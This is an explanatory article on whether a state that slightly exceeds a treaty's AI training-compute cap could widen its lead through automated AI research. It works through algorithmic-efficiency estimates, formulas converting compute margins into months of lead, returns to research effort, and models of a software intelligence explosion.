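# Could a Small Compute Lead Under an AI Treaty Grow Through Automated Research?

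## What is the argument that a small compute lead could grow?

Some proposals for an international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would limit the computing power, or compute, that a developer may use to train one model. Suppose two states agree to a training-compute cap of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP) per model. One state complies, and the other trains a model with 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The second state's margin, its training compute divided by the cap, is m = 1.3.

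A small compute lead could grow because an AI model may be able to help design a better AI model. That possibility is the only reason to worry about a lead this small. By comparison, a state that exceeded a limit on tanks by 30% would have 30% more tanks, but the extra tanks would not help it design better ones.

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In a training run, thousands of chips process text and other data, repeatedly adjusting those numbers until the model is good at predicting the data or completing set tasks. A run can now take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers.

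Training a model with more compute improves it fairly predictably, a regularity researchers call a scaling law. Dario Amodei illustrated this with round numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025): a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points, so 30% more compute would add a little over two.

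AI progress depends on how efficiently developers use compute as well as how much they have, and they keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls these improvements compute multipliers. A multiplier of 2 lets a developer reach the same performance for $5 million instead of $10 million. By his account, every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds one of about 2, and rarely finds one of about 10. In early 2025 he guessed that the total gain was roughly fourfold a year.

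The accumulated effect of these findings is algorithmic efficiency (A), the capability that a unit of training compute yields. Multiply it by physical training compute (C) and the result is effective compute:

E = C × A

A training-compute cap limits compute (C) but not algorithmic efficiency (A). If both states use the same methods, the cheater's effective compute is 1.3 times its rival's. If the rival then finds a method 1.3 times as efficient and keeps it to itself, that one fairly good idea erases the lead without either state breaking another rule.

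Automated research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers. Partial automation already exists. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that AI systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that the systems did on their own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These figures are self-reported, and writing most of the code falls short of doing most of the research.

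Full automation would make the research workforce much larger. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. That output would match the work of some 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues say the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that an expert-level system would need no more compute to run than today's systems, which may be optimistic.

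More efficient software also lets a company run more of these researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of copies a company can run as A × K / c, where A is the efficiency of the software, K is the compute available for running models, and c is the compute each copy needs. If A rises tenfold, the same chips can run ten times as many copies, which could then improve the software further. If this feedback compressed years of AI progress into months or less without additional chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

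### The argument step by step

Put together, these pieces make an argument in four steps, each with its own assumption.

1. The cheater trains with 1.3 times the permitted compute and gets a better model than its rival has. This assumes that the scaling laws still hold at that size and that the cheater's methods are as good as the rival's. A cheater whose methods are a quarter less efficient has gained nothing, since 1.3 × 0.75 is slightly below 1.
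2. The better model does AI research that the rival's model cannot yet do, or does it faster, so automated research starts sooner for the cheater. This assumes that a small difference in general capability makes a real difference in research. It is easiest to believe if there is a threshold, such as the ability to carry a project to its end without a human stepping in, and the margin happens to lift one model over it while the other falls just short.
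3. The research yields better methods, algorithmic efficiency rises, and the cheater's next model is stronger for the same compute. This assumes that useful findings keep coming after the easy ones run out (researchers express this as the returns to research effort) and that the cheater has enough compute to test its ideas.
4. The stronger model does still better research, and the gap widens with each turn of the loop. This assumes that the cheater's research stays ahead of the rival's at every turn and that the rival does not get hold of the findings.

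Software findings do feed back into training, though Whitfill and Wu's example is modest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut language models' training time by 1%. About 26 gains of that size, compounded, would match a 30% compute lead.

The speed of the loop also matters. If each cycle needs a new three-month training run, the loop can complete at most four cycles a year, however many automated researchers there are. Chan and colleagues list long training runs among the factors that could slow an intelligence explosion, along with diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, and tasks that are hard to automate. They add that a developer can get around the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, though they say it is unclear how far this can go.

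The argument describes only the cheater, so its assumption about the rival is easy to miss. The rival also does research with its own model, trained right up to the cap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each turn of the loop doubles algorithmic efficiency for both states. If the cheater starts 1.3 times ahead, it is still 1.3 times ahead after five turns. Now suppose the cheater's better model lets it gain a factor of 2.2 per turn against the rival's 2. After five turns, the cheater is about 2.1 times ahead. If the rival learns the cheater's methods along the way, the gap drops back to 1.3, because only the extra chips then separate them. Whether the lead grows depends on whether a 30% difference in training compute produces a lasting difference in research speed.

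### Where the idea comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that such a machine could design better ones, and he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). The passage supports the claim that progress could speed up, but it compares machines with people and doesn't address which of two rivals with nearly equal machines would end up ahead.

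In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that if an intelligence explosion is rapid, a lead of "mere months" could plausibly be decisive, because a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. He concluded that an AI arms control treaty would be unstable. Arms control in the 1980s was stable, he wrote, because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could have overwhelmed the other with a crash programme. He argued that disarmament to very low levels, or during rapid technical change, is unstable because a treaty-breaker can start a crash programme and race past everyone else.

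That claim is strong but conditional, and the same essay gives reasons to doubt it. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to build an advantage in algorithms equivalent to having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. But he also expected China to erase that advantage by stealing the methods, unless security improved a great deal. He thought the key methods could be explained in a one-hour call. If theft can erase a hundredfold advantage, a 1.3-fold one is not safe either.

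Amodei's version, from January 2025, is more cautious. He wrote that because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems, there is "at least the possibility" that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The sentence is often quoted in this debate, usually without its context. Amodei was writing about export controls, and he meant the lead of a country with millions of advanced chips over a country that could not get them. His sentence lends much less support to the idea that a 30% lead would become durable.

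Most recently, Chan and colleagues wrote that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn "a modest lead in military R&D or operations into a decisive one". They say the spread of capabilities between actors could prevent this.

The counterargument relies on diffusion, the spread of methods and models from leader to follower through publication, imitation, staff movement or theft. Rivals who obey the cap would also have automated researchers only slightly weaker than the cheater's, and would pick up much of what the cheater found. On this view, the cheater's extra compute would give it a lead of a few months that would not grow.

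### Margin, time lead and capability gap

People on the two sides of this debate often mean different things by "lead", which can refer to at least three quantities. The compute margin is the cheater's training compute relative to the cap. The time lead is the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. The capability gap is the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's at a given moment.

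A fixed compute margin gives a shorter time lead when algorithms improve faster, which helps the treaty. Suppose that the cap stays fixed and algorithmic efficiency doubles every six months. A rival with 1.3 times less compute then makes up the difference through better methods in a little over two months. If efficiency doubles every three months, the rival needs only half as long.

A fixed time lead becomes a larger capability gap as progress speeds up. If a follower always stays exactly eight weeks behind and effective compute doubles every six months, the leader has about 1.2 times the follower's effective compute. If automated research shortens the doubling time to two weeks, eight weeks is four doublings, and the leader has 16 times as much. Evidence that rivals would stay only two months behind therefore doesn't show that the capability gap would stay small. How much military or economic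 advantage a 16-fold gap would give is a separate question, as is whether eight weeks would be long enough to use it.

"Months behind" can mean two things. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an agreed pause in AI development, distinguishes the calendar lag (how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now) from the catch-up time (how long the leader could halt and still be ahead). In the paper's main scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops, because most of its progress (81% at the start) comes from diffusion, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. If the follower had the same six-month lag but as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. These figures are scenario inputs or results calculated from them. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from a worked example by the AI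 Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured the 81%.

### Two kinds of cheater

The state in the opening example is a declared developer that overshoots the cap. Inspectors know about its data centres, and apart from the one oversized run it operates like other developers. It still has a great deal of legal compute, because a training run uses only part of what a developer owns. Amodei gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that put the cost of training its V3 model at about $6 million but, according to press reports, had 50,000 chips, which he valued at around $1 billion. Companies use the extra chips to develop the ideas behind the model. An overshooting developer would therefore have ample compute for experiments and for running automated researchers. Its compliant rivals would too, so its only advantage would be the amount by which it exceeded the cap.

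A secret project, meaning an undeclared AI programme run in breach of the treaty, has far less compute than the legal sector but ignores the rules. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China, is the best-known example of a treaty it might evade. Rodriguez and Cox report, in their summary of a podcast on the plan, that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that states could declare. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* cited a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of detection. An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, and 1.5 million of them is a small share of total AI compute.

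The margin hardly matters for a secret project. It can train a model of whatever size its chips allow and pursue research that the treaty forbids, so any lead has to come from algorithmic efficiency. It can also use whatever the legal sector publishes. In the same discussion, someone replying on the plan's behalf explained that it lets legal compute grow but heavily limits algorithmic progress because algorithms, unlike compute, spread to secret projects.

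The treaty-breaker in Aschenbrenner's essay cheats in secret. Gan also models a secret advance, in which one state resumes its whole programme while the other stays paused. Under a cap the rival would keep working, so a result about breaking a pause probably overstates what a cheater could gain by breaking a cap. Even under a pause, the advantage need not last. When Gan lets the weaker state advance in secret for the full 36 months of a pause, it overtakes the paused leader. After restarting, however, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. This is because the weaker state has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace.

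## How many months of lead does a little extra compute buy?

At the rates of algorithmic progress researchers have estimated, a 30% compute margin probably gives the cheater between three weeks and three months before a rival at the cap makes up the difference with better methods.

To convert a margin into months, suppose both states start with the same methods, and choose units in which the rival's effective compute today is 1 and the cheater's is m. The rival keeps training at the cap while its algorithmic efficiency grows at a continuous rate of g a year, so after t years its effective compute is e^(gt). It reaches the cheater's present level when e^(gt) = m, which gives

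t = ln(m) / g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Researchers usually express the rate as a yearly multiple. "3x a year" means that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third in a year, and the continuous rate is then g = ln(3), or about 1.10. A margin of 1.3 is therefore worth 0.262 / 1.10 = 0.24 years, or 2.9 months.

The cheater's methods also improve in the meantime, so the lead stays at 2.9 months as long as g is the same for both states.

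### How fast do methods improve?

The margin is easy to state, but g is hard to measure because developers seldom publish their training compute. Models also soon score so well on most benchmarks (standard tests) that the scores no longer show which model is better.

The figure of 3x a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* compares how well more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in standard collections of text. It fits a scaling law in which each unit of model size and training data counts for more the later the model appeared. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an improvement of about 2.7x a year, which people round to 3x. Over that interval, the formula gives a lead of 1.7 to 5.4 months for a compute margin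 of 1.3.

This estimate is now mainly of historical interest because its data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The data leave out post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason through problems. Developers have relied heavily on post-training since reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

In December 2025, researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, and Google DeepMind published a higher figure of about 6x. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then modelled a model's place on the scale as

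capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation contains small and large models built to the same recipe, so the differences within it come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives g = 1.77, or about 6x a year.

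By the same numbers, a 30% compute margin adds little capability at any one moment. The gain is 0.168 × ln(1.3) = 0.044 points, about 8% of the 0.56-point step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

The uncertainty is large because k rests on 12 models. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x, and the researchers put the full range at 1x to 50x. They got 2.7x, with an interval of 1.1x to 6.5x, when they estimated k from every model with known training compute. An ordinary regression gave 20x. At 1.1x a year, a 30% margin would be worth 33 months, but 1.1x is the low end of one interval, not a best guess.

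The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of dangerous AI. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how fast the smallest amount of compute used to reach a given score fell. He did this for a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median fall across scores was 16x a year. A mean that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most was 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

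The results for individual scores ranged from 2x to about 30,000x, so neither average is very reliable. A commenter on Scher's post objected to including two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, because their developers had reputedly used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both and got 44x for the weighted mean and the same 16x for the median, and the commenter withdrew that objection. The commenter still thought the method overestimates progress, because developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks and because reasoning models use more compute when they answer, which isn't counted in training compute. Scher's overall guess for the coming year was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

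### Why catching up is faster than leading

The 3x and 60x estimates differ partly because the studies measured different things. Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach an already achieved level falls. The other two studies were meant to estimate frontier progress, which is how much the best models improve from better methods alone.

Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because the follower knows that the goal is reachable and may have heard how the leader got there. The follower can also train a smaller model on the outputs of the leader's model, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities using about 3% of the compute. Distillation doesn't help anyone go beyond the original model, so it helps followers much more than it speeds up progress at the frontier.

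Catch-up figures can also count one developer's inefficiency as progress by the whole field. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute. That gap shows only that one company trained more efficiently than another, but treating it as the field's rate of progress would give 5x a month, or 244 million-fold a year.

If the cheater sells access to its new model, rivals can learn from the model's outputs, so the catch-up rate is the better guide. The frontier rate is closer if the cheater keeps the model to itself, because rivals then have to rely on their own research and whatever others publish. A cheater that wants to protect a small lead therefore has a reason not to sell access.

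The table gives the lead in months for four margins. The 3x and 6x columns are for a cheater that keeps its model private, and the 60x column is for one whose rivals can copy from its model.

| Margin (m) | Efficiency grows 3x a year | 6x a year | 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 7.4 | 3.2 |

The uncertainty about g matters as much as the size of the breach. A cheater that exceeds the cap by 30% when methods improve 3x a year gets a longer lead than one that uses twice the cap when they improve 60x a year. The lead grows less than proportionally with the size of the breach, because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio of compute used to the cap. Using three times the cap gives about four times the lead of exceeding it by 30%, but takes nearly seven times the excess compute.

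Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is probably the most useful source for a single best guess. Its author, Anson Ho, worked on both of the Epoch studies and reviews the published estimates, including his own. He estimates about 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. At those rates, a margin of 1.3 is worth about 1.4 months, with an interval of 0.8 to 4.5 months.

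He also reports an objection to his 2024 paper that he calls potentially devastating. The paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false, and the economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result a long way in either direction. The true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. The formula also assumes that the two states have equally good methods, so a cheater whose methods start two months behind its rival's never gets the 1.8-month lead.

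Every lead in the table for a 30% margin is shorter than a three-month training run. If methods improve 6x a year, a rival that began its run two months after the cheater, using the better methods available by then, would end up with an equally good model. With margins this small, the timing of training runs could easily determine which state has the best model in any given month.

### What if the treaty slows research as well?

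When g is lower, the same compute margin gives a longer lead. This matters because many proposals would restrict research as well as compute. There is good reason to restrict both, since a compute cap by itself does little to stop capabilities from rising. If efficiency grows 6x a year and the cap stays where it is, every compliant state can legally reach the 30% cheater's level 1.8 months later.

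In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) draws that conclusion for a treaty that bans training above a threshold. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, cites the range of 3x to 60x a year and argues that governments would probably need some limits on AI research to hold progress back for more than a few months. If those limits cut efficiency growth to 1.5x a year, a margin of 1.3 would be worth 7.8 months.

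Barnett also notes that governments would have to lower the threshold if better methods made dangerous models possible beneath it. That changes the formula. If the treaty lowers the cap at a continuous rate c, the rival's effective compute grows at only g − c, and the lead becomes

t = ln(m) / (g − c)

If efficiency grows 6x a year and the cap halves every year, the rival's effective compute grows 3x a year, and the 30% margin gives a lead of 2.9 months, compared with 1.8 under a constant cap. If the cap falls exactly as fast as efficiency rises, the treaty freezes compliant states' capabilities. They never match the cheater's first model, so the cheater keeps its lead even if it never improves that model.

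The capability gap is still only 1.3 in each of these cases. A longer lead gives the cheater more time to use a slightly better model, but it doesn't make the model any better, and it gives inspectors more time to find the breach. The danger of a slow treaty lies more in what the cheater can do with the time, particularly if it also ignores the research limits.

A compute cap might slow algorithmic progress even without limits on research, because some methods help mainly at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. In Ho's account of the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the total gain from newer methods exceeds 20,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues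 attribute 72% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and training data.

If that pattern holds, much of the progress that researchers have measured as a stream of new ideas came from a few ideas that yielded larger gains as training runs grew. A fixed cap would cut off that source of progress, and g would fall. The evidence is thin, though. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the headline figure extrapolates over five orders of magnitude, and the team did not test post-training or better data. Ho thinks better data explains a good part of recent progress, and he notes that capabilities kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

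### A forecast of slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a compute slowdown would affect AI progress. It measures progress by the time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

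In their theory, the time horizon depends on effective compute (A × C), as in the formula above. Algorithmic efficiency depends in turn on the compute a developer spends on experiments, and new ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. After an adjustment period, efficiency grows in proportion to experiment compute. Since both the time horizon and research compute had grown at steady exponential rates, they conclude that one is proportional to the other. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

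The theory implies that, for models built with the same methods, a graph of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In a test on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after correcting for models that had too little training data for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so 30% more training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 13%. A cheater's model that would otherwise manage ten-hour tasks would manage tasks of a little over 11 hours.

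The paper doesn't treat the test as decisive. The test covers only two model families, and the line flattens somewhat at the top. The paper estimates most time horizons from other benchmarks, and it measures those of the Llama models less carefully than METR normally does.

They then used OpenAI's projections, in which its compute grows at roughly the old pace until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Under these projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening suggests, the delays get longer, increasing from two years to seven for week-long tasks. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

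These forecasts assume that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. The forecast delays therefore hold only until automated researchers can make up for scarce compute, if they ever can.

The paper also describes slower growth in all of a developer's research compute, whereas a training-compute cap limits only the size of single runs. In its equations, a developer under such a cap would keep improving its algorithms as long as its experiment compute grew. The months of lead change only if the treaty slows that growth too. The paper estimates algorithmic progress at 3.5x a year, with an interval of roughly 2x to 37x. At 3.5x, a 30% margin gives a lead of 2.5 months. If experiment compute grew half as fast, the lead would be five months. If experiment compute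 stopped growing, algorithmic progress would gradually slow towards zero and the lead would keep getting longer, though the cheater's research would also slow unless it had chips that the treaty did not cover.

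## When does automated research start to speed itself up?

Automated research speeds itself up if each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice as much research effort as the doubling before it. Most central estimates for AI software meet this condition, some only narrowly, but their uncertainty ranges usually include values that don't.

The estimates above of a lead of three weeks to three months assume that efficiency grows at a constant rate (g), however good AI systems become. Automated research could make this assumption false, because better software would then raise g.

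### The growth equation

Economists who study AI progress usually start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how an economy accumulates ideas. Applied to AI software, it is

dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency (A) rises. E is research effort, and c is a constant that fixes the units. The long-run outcome depends on the two exponents.

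λ measures how well parallel effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

g = c × E^λ / A^β

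If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, doubling A halves the growth rate. Chan and colleagues point out a similar pattern in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, which have all needed far more research labour to keep progress at the same rate.

Full automation makes E depend on A. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of automated researchers rises in proportion to A, and substituting A for E gives

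g = k × A^(λ−β)

where k is another constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises every time software improves. If λ is smaller, it falls. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

Strictly, E is proportional to A only when better software reduces the compute needed to run AI systems. Developers can also use better methods to train a more capable model with the same compute, which gives them better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues use the same equation for that case by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, an assumption they describe as potentially questionable.

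The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio of the two exponents, λ/β. r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They use a toy model to illustrate what different values of r mean. One automated researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. The time to the next doubling depends on how many papers that doubling needs.

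| Regime | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | r in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| Steady | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| Accelerating | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but progress accelerates in the last one because the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty does.

A feedback loop that is slowing down can still produce fast progress for a while. In an example from Forethought, software efficiency doubles in the first month after full automation. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3 instead, the doublings after the first month take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and 4.8 days.

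The compute margin (m) does not appear in r. A state that exceeds the cap by 30% may start automated research sooner, but λ and β describe the difficulty of AI research, which is the same for a compliant rival that has automated its own research.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe r for fully automated research yet, so researchers estimate it from human research. They compare how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew.

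Forethought's argument rests mostly on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated a median r of 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. An r of 1.4 means that effort doubled roughly every 13 months while efficiency doubled every nine.

Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The estimates are 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation) and 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Forethought considers these less relevant to the most advanced AI than image recognition. That is reasonable, though image recognition is also quite different from today's language models.

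Chan and colleagues rely on later estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The central values fall between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI. For language models, the closest match to the systems that would do automated research, r is 1.9, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 3.2. This is the only one of the three intervals that lies entirely above 1. For computer vision, r is 1.3, with an interval of 0.7 to 2.1. The interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

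These estimates may be too high for developers under a treaty. They cover years when developers' compute grew very quickly, so they can credit researchers with gains that needed larger training runs, such as much of the gain from the transformer. Chan and colleagues conclude that r would be lower if compute were fixed or growing slowly. A cap on training compute would fix the size of the largest legal run, and a cheater who exceeded the cap by 30% would be in nearly the same position as everyone else.

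Other problems could push the estimates in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting authors who published in a field, which misses ideas from neighbouring fields and counts people whose work contributed nothing. If neighbouring fields grew at a different rate, the estimate of r is wrong. Published estimates also use training efficiency, while the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently a developer can run them. Nobody knows whether returns to research are similar for both.

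The estimates of r may also be too low. Most of them leave out post-training, and a more capable AI researcher may contribute more than the equation implies, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace a brilliant one.

Economists have tested this equation on growth rates of a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion would mean much faster growth, and nobody has evidence that the equation still works at such rates.

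### How fast would progress become?

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stays at the estimated level and neither compute nor data becomes a bottleneck, AI software would be improving ten times as fast as today within about 1.5 years of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Averaging the estimates for the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings, when software is about 360 times as efficient as at the start. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, nine doublings take 17 months.

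The λ of 1.40 in this calculation looks too high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. In the usual version of the model, which the philosopher Toby Ord sets out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), λ is 1 or below because researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

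The time also depends heavily on how far r is above 1. The table assumes that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months until progress is ten times as fast | Efficiency gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 96% | 91 | about 10¹⁵-fold |
| 1.2 | 89% | 37 | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.4 | 82% | 23 | 3,200-fold |
| 1.9 | 72% | 14 | 130-fold |

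At an r of 1.07, the loop does accelerate, but a tenfold speed-up takes more than seven years and requires an efficiency gain that may not be physically possible. Knowing that r is above 1 is therefore not enough to judge how dangerous a short lead would be. The loop accelerates at an r of either 1.1 or 1.9, but only 1.9 would produce a dramatic change while a small lead lasted.

These calculations start at today's pace, but replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of automated ones would probably make progress jump at once, before any feedback begins. Davidson and Thomas Houlden include that jump in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

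Their simulation begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's chips stay fixed from then on. The simulation runs many times, each time drawing different values for the quantities that matter most:

- **The initial jump.** Software progress becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Part of the evidence is a survey of five AI researchers, whose guesses for overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times as fast.
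- **The returns to research effort.** Here r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden started from the historical estimates, then adjusted them for limited experiment compute and for AI systems becoming smarter.
- **The distance to the upper limit.** Software can become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before it can improve no further.

In about 60% of the runs, software improvements alone produce more than three years of AI progress in under a year. In about 20%, they produce more than ten years' worth. When the limit is four months instead of a year, the shares are about 40% and 10%.

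"Three years of progress" means progress at the recent overall rate, and the simulation assumes that half of that came from more compute. Achieving it in one year through software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. Forethought equates three years of progress with a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute and compares it with the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT.

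Much of the 60% figure comes from the initial jump in speed. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed there, a year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. That requires no further acceleration, only that r is high enough to keep the pace from falling quickly. Ten years of overall progress in one year would require software progress to average 20 times its earlier pace, so it needs either a very large initial jump or a feedback loop that accelerates for a long time.

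Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. Chan and colleagues' forecast is not independent confirmation, since Eth and Davidson are among its authors and it uses the same kind of historical data.

### The upper limit to software efficiency

With r above 1, the growth equation implies infinite efficiency on a finite date. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, that date is about 19 months after full automation and two months after progress becomes ten times as fast. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects efficiency to become infinite. Something has to stop the growth, and how much the loop matters depends on how high efficiency gets before then.

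Forethought's simulation lowers r by the same amount each time software doubles in efficiency, so that r reaches zero at the limit. Progress stops accelerating when r falls to 1, well before software reaches the limit. If r starts at 1.2, this happens after a sixth of the doublings. If the limit is a 10¹⁰-fold gain, or about 33 doublings, progress accelerates only until software is about 46 times as efficient. After that, each doubling takes longer than the last.

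For those values, the formula gives a surprisingly small acceleration. Even if parallel effort adds up perfectly, progress peaks at about 1.5 times the pace it had just after the initial jump. If r instead starts at 3.6, it stays above 1 for 72% of the distance, and the acceleration is far larger.

Where the limit lies is mostly guesswork. Forethought's starting point is that a system trained with 10²⁸ FLOP could become about 10⁴ times as efficient before it learned as efficiently as a human. Better data and learning algorithms might then take it further than the human brain, but how much further is very uncertain. The steady fall in r is also an assumption, and Davidson and Houlden say it could be too aggressive or too conservative.

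### Why the length of the loop matters

The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, so every small improvement immediately makes the researchers better. In practice, a developer first has to design a change, test it and put it into a working system. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time and argues that earlier models neglected it.

He compares the process to a microphone placed 30 metres from its own loudspeaker. The sound gets louder in steps about a tenth of a second long, because it has to travel those 30 metres before the microphone picks it up again. In AI research, the steps could last months.

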